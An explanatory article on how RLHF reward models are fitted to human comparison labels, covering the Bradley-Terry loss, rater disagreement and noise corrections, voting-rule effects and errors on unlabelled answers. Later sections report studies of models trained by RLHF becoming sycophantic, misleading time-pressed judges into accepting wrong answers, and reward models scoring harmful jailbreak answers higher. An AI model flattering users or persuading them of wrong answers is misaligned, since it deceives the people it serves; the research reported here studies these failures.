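# Why a reward model's score is not the human label, and what the difference does to the model trained on it

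## How a reward model is trained from human labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers mostly apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to predict text. Predicting text isn't enough, because the most likely continuation of a page from the internet is often not a helpful answer to a question. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. RLHF turns such choices into a numerical score, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher.

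Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Researchers call the model trained this way the policy. For any prompt, the policy gives each possible answer a probability, and training shifts those probabilities. The reference policy is the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began.

### The three steps, and why people need a stand-in

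A project at OpenAI on summarising Reddit posts shows the method in a plain form. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. People label answers. The researchers took several summaries of a post, some from the current policy, some from older models and some from the post's own author, and sent them out in pairs. Hired labellers picked the better summary of each pair. The dataset that came of it holds 64,832 comparisons.
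2. A reward model learns from the labels. This is a separate network that reads a post and a summary and outputs one number, the score.
3. The policy learns from the scores. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable.

The researchers can then collect labels on the new policy's summaries and repeat the process. Other accounts count the stages of the same work differently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, begins one stage earlier, with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers that people wrote. It then treats labelling and fitting the reward model as a single step, as does Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

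Reinforcement learning needs a reward model because it requires judgements faster than people can supply them. Each InstructGPT policy produced 256,000 answers during its training, in 500 batches of 512, and each batch had to be scored before the next could start. Without a reward model, labellers would have had to score every batch throughout training. Ouyang and colleagues did collect many labels beforehand. Their contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, or roughly 130,000 to 300,000 answers in all, which is comparable to the output of one training run. But one reward model served policies of three different sizes, and the prompts for the reinforcement learning step had no human labels. The shortage is far worse in game playing and simulated robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), whose labellers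 gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, call direct human reward "prohibitively expensive".

### True reward, human label and score

In everyday talk, "the reward" can mean any of three quantities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example that helps distinguish them. Someone asked two language models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

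The human label is the record of that choice, one bit of information about two answers. The true reward, which nobody observes, is how good each answer is by the standard people mean to apply. Here that standard would cover accuracy and perhaps whether the advice to check was useful or tiresome. The score is the number the reward model outputs for each answer, perhaps 1.9 for one and −0.4 for the other. Liu and colleagues treat the true reward as a latent quantity, inferred from noisy choices, and the fitted reward as a surrogate for it.

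Labels can miss the true reward even when the labellers do exactly as asked. In the summarisation project, the standard was the researchers' own judgement of how faithfully a summary conveys a post to someone who cannot read the post. They hired labellers only because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. In an earlier project, the summaries had pleased the labellers but disappointed the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues quote that project's report of "a mismatch between the notion of quality we wanted our model to learn" and the quality that the labellers evaluated. A milder mismatch occurred with InstructGPT. The team told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, explaining that these were what it really cared about.

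The residual is the reward model's prediction minus the human label on a training example, which anyone with the data can compute. The score error is the score minus the true reward, with both on the same scale. Researchers can compute it only in experiments where the true reward is known. Training uses only the residuals, so it reduces the score error only to the extent that the labels carry information about the true reward.

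### From two scores to a predicted choice

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small new one. The rest of the network represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's LLaMA 7B). The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to get the score.

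A difficulty comes up at once. The network outputs a number for one answer, while the label is about two. To train one on the other, researchers need a rule that turns a pair of scores into a prediction about a choice. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who presented it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s as a way to rate players from tournament results. Write Δ for A's score minus B's. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is

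P(A beats B) = σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give Δ = 0 and a 50% chance that A is preferred. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The odds on A are e^Δ to 1, so each extra point of lead multiplies them by about 2.7. Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, which corresponds to a Δ of about 2.3.

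Now the label can enter. Let z be 1 if the person preferred A and 0 if the person preferred B. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy between prediction and label:

L = −z ln σ(Δ) − (1 − z) ln(1 − σ(Δ)).

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each comparison. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln σ(Δ), which is small when the model gave A a high probability of being chosen and large when it gave A a low one. Ouyang et al. and Stiennon et al. write the loss in this shorter form because they always list the preferred answer first. The method is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers.

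Training needs the slope of the loss, that is, how L changes as Δ changes. The derivative of σ(Δ) is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)). The first term of the loss therefore contributes −z(1 − σ(Δ)), the second contributes (1 − z)σ(Δ), and when we add them the products cancel:

dL/dΔ = σ(Δ) − z.

This is the residual, prediction minus label. The human judgement reaches the reward model through this number and through nothing else.

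### One update, worked through

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7. Then Δ = 0.5, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.622. The residual is 0.622 − 1 = −0.378 if the person chooses A, and 0.622 − 0 = +0.622 if the person chooses B.

Training moves against the slope. A's score enters Δ with a plus sign, so it changes by minus the residual times a step size. B's enters with a minus sign and changes by the same amount in the other direction. Imagine for a moment that training could move the two scores directly, with a step size of 0.1:

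| | Person chose A (z = 1) | Person chose B (z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | −0.378 | +0.622 |
| A's score | 1.2 → 1.238 | 1.2 → 1.138 |
| B's score | 0.7 → 0.662 | 0.7 → 0.762 |
| Predicted chance of A | 0.622 → 0.640 | 0.622 → 0.593 |

Training on a label raises the reward model's score for the preferred answer and lowers its score for the other. The change is larger when the label contradicts the model's prediction. Answer B still has the lower score after a person has chosen it, because one label changes the scores only slightly.

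If many people judged this pair and 62.2% of them chose A, the upward pushes on Δ in one column would exactly cancel the downward pushes in the other, and the scores would stay where they are. The loss therefore pulls the prediction towards the share of people who choose A, whereas each person's label records only a choice of A or B.

The pairs that move the reward model most are those it scores in the opposite order to the label, by a wide margin. Some of those will be pairs the labeller got wrong. For a pair with a known winner, the gradient is weighted by 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.95 when the winner is three points behind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this weight correctly but wrongly says that it makes the updates largest for pairs with similar scores.

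In a real network, training changes scores only by changing the weights that produce them. In the last layer, the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, and the slope for each weight is the residual times the difference between A's and B's values on that feature. Suppose one feature tracks polite openings, and A opens politely while B does not. If the labeller prefers A, training raises the weight on that feature, and every other answer with a polite opening scores a little higher, whatever its prompt. A label on one pair therefore affects the scores of answers that no labeller has seen.

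### Ratings in place of comparisons

Instead of comparing answers, a person can rate a single answer, for instance from 1 to 5. The natural loss is then half the squared difference between score and rating, L = ½(s − z)², where s is the score and z is now the rating. Its slope with respect to s is s − z, which is again prediction minus label, so the update has the same form as before and moves the score toward the rating.

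Suppose three people rate the same answer 2, 3 and 4. The reward model can give that answer only one score, because its input is the same each time. A score of 2 leaves squared differences of 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 5. A score of 3 leaves 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2, the lowest possible total. The best fit is the average of the labels, which here matches one label and misses the other two by a point each. If the ratings were 2, 2 and 5, the best fit would still be 3, and it would match none of them. In both cases, a model that gives a score of 3 has learned everything it can from these labels, even though some error remains.

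Comparisons are nonetheless the usual choice. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert describes common practice as training on relative orderings and keeping ratings as extra information. The reason is that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, as Christiano and colleagues found. They also tried a squared-error fit to exact rewards from a program instead of human ratings. On simulated robots, this did much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size.

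Comparison labels usually omit the degree of preference. Some labelling forms ask for it, with a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training, so a near tie and a clear win produce the same label. Lambert describes how Meta's Llama 2 team restored some of the lost information by subtracting a margin m from Δ inside the loss, which becomes −ln σ(Δ − m). If the winner had a rating of 5 and the loser a rating of 2, the margin could be 3. In the worked example above, with Δ = 0.5 and A the winner, the residual would change from −0.378 to −0.924, so training would push the two scores apart much harder. The team dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns at larger scale.

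Tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, allow an intermediate case. Each answer has its own label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the loss is the same cross-entropy as before with σ(s) in place of σ(Δ). Lambert calls a network trained this way an outcome reward model. Its output is a predicted probability that the answer is correct, unlike an ordinary score trained on comparisons.

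### Why a score cannot be read as a label

The most obvious difference between a comparison label and a score is that the label compares two answers, while the score rates one. Knowing that A was better than B doesn't show whether A was good. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative, and that labellers sometimes have to choose between two wrong answers. A high score therefore means that an answer resembles answers that labellers preferred, which may have been wrong.

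Each answer's single score also has to fit every pair the answer appears in, and sometimes no set of scores fits all the pairs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three answers. In it, 52.5% of people prefer A to B, 52.5% prefer A to C, and 62.2% prefer B to C, and there are enough labels for each pair that these shares are known exactly. If C's score is set to zero, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A about 0.27 and B about 0.33, so B scores higher than A even though a majority prefers A to B.

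B's big win over C raises B's score, while A's narrow win over C holds A's score down, and the head-to-head result between A and B is too slight to outweigh this. At the best fit, each answer's residuals add up to zero over its pairs, but the model is still wrong on every pair. It understates A's chance against B by about four percentage points and overstates A's chance against C by the same amount. More labels would not help, because the labels are already as good as they can be. The errors come from assuming that all these preferences reflect positions on one line.

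Scores also have no natural zero. Adding 100 to both of the earlier scores, 1.2 and 0.7, leaves the difference at 0.5, the prediction at 0.622, and the loss unchanged. In statistical terms, as Liu and colleagues put it, comparison data can identify only differences in reward. The unit of the scale is not arbitrary, though, because doubling the original scores would double Δ and change the prediction from 0.622 to 0.731.

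Developers therefore choose a zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with example answers written by their labellers. This fixes one constant for the whole reward model, but when both answers in every comparison respond to the same prompt, the labels don't determine a separate constant for each prompt either. We could add 5 to all scores for one prompt and subtract 3 from all scores for another without changing any prediction. The constant that a particular network adds for each prompt depends on its weights, not on the labels, so a score of 2 for a recipe and a score of 1 for a poem do not show that the recipe is better.

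In the standard set-up, labelers only compare answers to the same prompt, so the zero point of the reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the mathematics also allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. A labeler could judge, for example, whether a recipe is a better reply to its prompt than a poem is to its own, which would link the two prompts' zero points. The arbitrary zero does less harm in training the policy, because many algorithms subtract the average score of answers to the same prompt and use only the difference, called the advantage. It still misleads anyone who reads a raw score as a grade.

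A reward model outputs a score for any text, including gibberish, whether or not a human has labeled it. For an answer in the training data, we can compare the score with the label and measure the difference. The 256,000 answers in an InstructGPT training run had no labels, so this comparison was impossible. Their scores could still differ from the true reward, but nobody can observe that difference.

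Even on a labelled pair, the fit never arrives at the label. Suppose that one person has judged a pair once and chosen A. The loss is −ln σ(Δ), which equals ln(1 + e^(−Δ)), and here is what it does as Δ grows:

| Δ | Predicted chance of A | Residual | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | −0.953 | 3.049 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | −0.378 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0.127 |
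| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The term e^(−Δ) shrinks as Δ rises but never reaches zero, so the loss keeps falling and has no minimum. The prediction approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the residual stays slightly negative and training keeps pushing the two scores further apart. The best fit to a single comparison would therefore be an infinite lead for the winner. One person's choice between two summaries does not justify that conclusion, and the labeller may well have been close to indifferent.

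In practice training stops long before that. The pairs share one set of weights, so widening the gap on one pair disturbs others. Most developers also train on the data only once. Ouyang and colleagues found that with several passes the reward model quickly overfit, meaning it got worse on pairs it had not seen. Their use of rankings raised the risk, because a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs and each answer appears in eight of them. When they shuffled those pairs into one dataset, even a single pass caused overfitting. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, as a single item. The size of the winner's lead in a given pair therefore depends partly on the training schedule.

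A pair considered alone has a finite best-fit Δ only when its labels conflict. If four people judge the pair and three choose A, the loss is lowest at Δ = ln 3, about 1.1, where the prediction is 0.75. The residual is −0.25 for each of the three A labels and +0.75 for the B label. These residuals sum to zero, although the prediction matches none of the four labels.

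## Disagreement and mistakes in the human labels

### The loss that no reward model can remove

For the pair on which three of four people chose A, even the best fit (Δ ≈ 1.10, a prediction of 0.75) leaves an average loss of

−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562,

and no other prediction gives a lower one. A reward model that knew the exact share of people on each side would still have this loss. More confidence makes it worse. Predicting 0.95 for A gives an average loss of 0.787, which is higher than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 0.5.

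The reward model's accuracy has an upper limit for the same reason. The model ranks the two answers the same way every time, so it can match at most 75% of the labels on this pair.

For a whole dataset, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach depends on how often raters agree. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's labellers agreed on about 72.6% of comparisons. If the labellers split in the same proportion on every pair, the split would be about 84 to 16, and a perfect reward model would match 84% of the labels. If they were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect reward model would match only 73%. Their reward models matched 72.4% of labels from the people whose judgements the models had been trained on. That could be close to the best possible result or more than ten points short of it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

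### Slips, differences of taste and shared mistakes

Suppose four raters compare two summaries of a post, and three of them choose A, the longer one. The fourth rater may have skimmed the post or clicked the wrong button, or may consistently prefer short summaries. It is also possible that A contains a fluently worded error that only the fourth rater noticed.

The true reward favours A in the case of the slip and B in the case of the falsehood. If the raters differ in taste, whether it favours A or B depends on whose taste the developers mean to apply. The four labels are the same in every case, so the reward model always learns to score A 1.10 higher than B.

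Disagreement and mistakes are hard to separate in practice. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that people's preferences change during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. A rater who would choose differently next week therefore hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why real raters disagree. They obtained the individual labels for two datasets whose publishers had released only the aggregates. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both answers in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

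By that count, raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Raters significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one reasonable reading to 20% and 22%. Factual errors and garbled output, where one side is most likely to be simply wrong, contributed to 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58), but the figures still suggest that most disagreement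 does not come from carelessness.

### What noise estimates count

Other researchers do treat much of it as error. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
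| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues checked these labels with Cleanlab, a software library that finds labels at odds with a classifier's predictions. Nobody rechecked the labels by hand. In its usual form, the method trains a classifier on part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest, then repeats this with different parts until every example has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it. It flags an example if the classifier gives a different label a probability at least as high as it typically gives that label on examples that carry it.

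Such a method can't tell a mistake from a minority view. On our three-to-one pair, an accurate classifier gives A a 75% chance, so the B label is the natural one to flag, whether the fourth rater clicked the wrong button or likes short summaries. If the classifier is wrong, it may also flag good labels.

The jump from 6% to 39% probably also arose because comparisons were turned into labels for single answers. The three datasets with low estimates have ratings of individual answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people favoured. Pan and colleagues worked with one label per answer, and their 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are twice the number of comparisons in that dataset's training set. This suggests that they labelled each winner good and each loser bad. A good answer that lost to a better one would then be labelled bad, and a classifier that rated it good would flag the label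 even though no rater had made a mistake. The 38.97% is therefore better read as how often the labels conflicted with a classifier than as how often people made mistakes.

### What one score does to a divided population

Many developers remove disagreement before training by keeping only the majority's choice, so a three-to-one vote gives the reward model the same label as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points where raters agreed, 1.22 where they diverged, and 1.34 where they significantly preferred opposite answers. Training on every individual label narrowed the models' score gaps overall, but the gaps were still about as wide where raters diverged as where they agreed.

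Keeping every label doesn't remove the need to combine people's preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

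Suppose 20% of users are low-income and each gains 10 points from the information, while everyone else loses 1 point by having to read it. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so including it does more good than harm. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it, and the best-fit reward model scores that answer higher by ln 4, or 1.39, because comparisons record which answer each user prefers but not how much the user gains or loses. A squared-error fit to accurate ratings would learn the average benefit and rank the answer with the information higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to extreme preferences can also be dangerous.

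With more than two answers, the pooling follows a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts, assuming unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give each answer any score.

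*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. At the best fit, each answer's residuals sum to zero, so its average predicted chance of winning equals its average actual share of wins. The predicted average rises with the answer's score, so an answer with a higher score must have a higher Borda count.

Here is a small example. Of ten raters, six rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. Three rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. The Borda counts depend on which answers the researchers include (a paraphrase here does as well as the original against other answers, and splits the vote evenly with it):

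| Answers in the comparisons | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | A |
| A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 | B |
| A, B, C and one paraphrase of C | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.33 | B |
| A, B, C and two paraphrases of B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.18 | A |

People's preferences are the same in every row. B overtakes A when C is added, because B beats C so easily, and falls behind again when paraphrases of B make up more of the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical concern for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. The number of copies in the data depends on how developers sample and filter answers and has little to do with what people want.

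Halpern and colleagues show that taking majority votes first instead ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majorities they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. With A, B and C all compared, A now comes first because it wins both of its contests. So a step that looks like data cleaning changes which answer the policy learns to give. The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, and critics object that it rewards blandness. The Copeland rule gives a majority of 51% the same weight as a majority of 99%.

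Real datasets don't draw pairs uniformly either. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) simulated comparisons in which strong items mostly met strong items and weak items mostly met weak ones. Raw Borda-type scores did badly, because a weak item could score well by beating other weak ones. Fitting a model of the Bradley-Terry family accounts for opponents' strength, and it worked best when the simulated preferences followed that model. When they didn't, a method that made fewer assumptions was at least twice as accurate.

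Sometimes no single ranking represents the group. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Because the raters disagree, no model can have an average loss below 0.637. A model that gives each answer a single score can't get below 0.693, which it reaches by scoring all three equally.

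In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) trace the loss above the floor to two sources. The reward model's features may be too coarse to tell different answers apart, or they may distinguish the answers when no single score can reproduce the preferences among them. Richer features reduce the first source of loss but can increase the second by exposing more cycles like this one. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

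An experiment with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, shows what pooling can cost. Raters judged one half of the data by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the reward model isn't told which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one:

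| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model gave the harmful answer the higher score on a quarter of the jailbreaks. This can happen even if no rater made a mistake, because a harmful answer to a harmful request is often the more helpful one.

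### Corrections, and what each assumes

The oldest correction deals with slips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. A random answer picks A in half of those cases, so the predicted chance of an A label becomes

0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05.

This probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The correction matters most for labels that strongly contradict the reward model. If the reward model scores the human's preferred response five points below the other one, the slope of the loss has a size of 0.993 without the correction and 0.107 with it. Under the formula, such a label is probably a mistake, so it changes the reward model very little. The formula assumes that mistakes are equally common on easy and hard pairs and that they don't favor any kind of response.

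A random answer 10% of the time has the same effect as a reversed answer 5% of the time. More generally, if raters reverse their true choice with probability ρ, the chance of an A label is

(1 − ρ)σ(Δ) + ρ(1 − σ(Δ)).

Developers who know ρ can fit this expression to the labels and, with enough data, recover the preferences beneath the errors. The trouble is that ρ has to come from somewhere. Here is the best fit to the same three-to-one vote under different assumptions:

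| Assumed flip rate ρ | Implied true share for A | Best-fit Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 5% | 78% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 92% | 2.40 |
| 25% | 100% | no finite value |

A higher ρ brings the score closer to the truth if the fourth rater made a mistake, but it erases a real preference if that rater likes short summaries. Anyone who used the 38.97% estimate for HH-RLHF as a flip rate would conclude that A's score lead should be unlimited whenever more than 61% of raters choose A.

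Correcting for label errors can bring only a modest gain, even when the errors are artificial. Pan and colleagues took the three datasets with low noise estimates, converted the ratings into good or bad, and reversed 20% of the training labels. On clean test labels, a standard correction for flip rates reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.080 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.117 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.083 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Their own method, SelectiveRM, reduced the errors further, to 0.063, 0.107 and 0.057. It drops labels that conflict with those of similar answers, because it assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores. They acknowledge that this can fail when the errors follow a consistent pattern. The test used random flips, so it doesn't show how the method handles labels from a minority with consistent tastes.

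Soft labels preserve the disagreement by setting z to the share of raters who chose A. If three of the four raters chose A, developers set z to 0.75 instead of recording a win for A. The cross-entropy loss is linear in z, so this gives the same average slope as training on the four labels one by one, and the benefit comes from not reducing those labels to a majority vote.

When only one person has judged a pair, some developers set the soft label by the strength of that person's preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that uses 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". The corresponding best-fit leads are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. This prevents the unlimited lead that a single label produces, but it treats one person's strength of preference as a share of the population.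 Afsharrad and colleagues object that these numbers aren't based on a model of how people use the scale. They instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data, which still assumes that raters share the same boundaries.

A soft label also can't record why a vote was close. Fang, Han and colleagues note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by narrowing the gap between two scores. A pair of dull answers and a pair in which each answer delights half the raters both end up with Δ = 0.

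The mean-and-spread model of Siththaranjan and colleagues keeps these apart. For each answer, it predicts an average value m and a standard deviation s across raters. The chance that a person prefers A is

Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. The formula assumes that opinions of each answer follow a bell curve and that a rater's opinion of A is independent of the same rater's opinion of B.

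Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread as a warning sign. Their models attributed much more of the variation to hidden context on the combined HH-RLHF data than on either half alone, although the models had no information about the two sets of instructions. The researchers then ranked answers by an estimate from the low end of each predicted distribution instead of by its average. With the mean-and-spread model, this reduced the share of jailbreaks on which the harmful answer scored higher from 30.5% to 20.3%. With a version that predicts a whole histogram of values, the share fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Both models had done worse than the ordinary reward model's 25.1% when ranking by averages, so the improvement came from using the low estimate.

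Comparisons alone don't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every answer's average (m) and standard deviation (s) leaves all the predictions the same. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per answer are enough, each recording whether the answer clears a fixed threshold of quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of raters would put an answer above 0 but only 50% above 1. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the answer's average must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. In their experiments, the threshold labels came from other reward models and AI judges, whose errors then enter the new model.

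### Mistakes that most raters share

These corrections depend on labels conflicting with one another or with a classifier's predictions, so they help little when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose A is correct, B is wrong but confident, and three of four people choose B. The best fit now puts A's score 1.10 below B's (Δ = −1.10). A poorly trained reward model that scores the two answers equally has a higher loss, 0.693 compared with 0.562, but its scores are closer to the true reward. Each step that improves the fit moves the scores further from the true reward. If all four people choose B, the labels contain no sign of the mistake, and training increases B's lead without limit.

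Collecting more labels doesn't correct a mistaken majority either. It only measures the majority's preference more precisely. The measured share of people who prefer one response in a pair typically differs from the population's share by about five percentage points with 100 independent labels, and by about half a point with 10,000.

One such mistake is to reward agreement with the user. Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

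Another mistake is to accept a wrong answer because it is persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct, and compared answers from before and after RLHF. The models answered questions about long texts and wrote programs. RLHF made them better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and by 18.3 points on the programs. People with time to check every claim or run every program would presumably do better, but paid labellers are often short of time too. If these verdicts had become training labels, the reward model would have learned to score the persuasive wrong answers highly.

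OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. After an update on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

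This early assessment covered several changes made at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. Before release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead. User approval could not reveal the problem, because users approve of agreeable answers in a trial just as they do in training.

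Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another source of shared error. Raters who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may come to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer quick emotional validation. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, so high agreement between them would not rule out this error. The paper describes the mechanism, makes five predictions and outlines an audit, but it doesn't measure the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators rather than people who compare chatbot answers. It remains unknown whether the effect exists in preference data, or how large it is.

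## Errors of the reward model on new answers

Even if raters agree on what a good answer is and make no mistakes, the reward model's scores can still be wrong, because the labels cover only a tiny part of the answers that a policy can write. The reward model has to score the rest using what it learned from the labelled answers. It may have had too few examples to learn from, or it may have learned the wrong thing despite having many.

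### Answers with few comparisons

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a simple example of how a reward model can make errors. Answer A has a true reward of 1, and answers B and C have 0. People choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so they prefer A to either of the others 73% of the time. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B and only one of A with C.

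Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1, and answers B and C have 0. A thousand labels compare A with B, so the reward model's estimate of A's lead over B is close to its true value of 1. Only one label compares A with C, and it has a 27% chance of favouring C. If it does, the best fit puts C infinitely far above A, because no other label compares the two. A policy that maximises the score would then always answer C and get a true reward of 0 instead of 1. This can happen without any labelling mistake, because about a quarter of people prefer C to A and the researchers may happen to ask one of them.

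Most pairs in real preference data appear only once, like A and C. Shared weights usually limit the resulting error, because a new answer resembles many labelled ones and their labels all affect its score. This doesn't work for rare features. If only one comparison in the data includes an answer in verse, its label alone determines the weight on verse.

The example also shows why one pass over the data often works well. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, one training step on the whole dataset moves each answer's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Suppose A won 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with B and lost its only comparison with C. Its wins minus losses are then 461, compared with −462 for B and +1 for C, so the step gives A by far the highest score.

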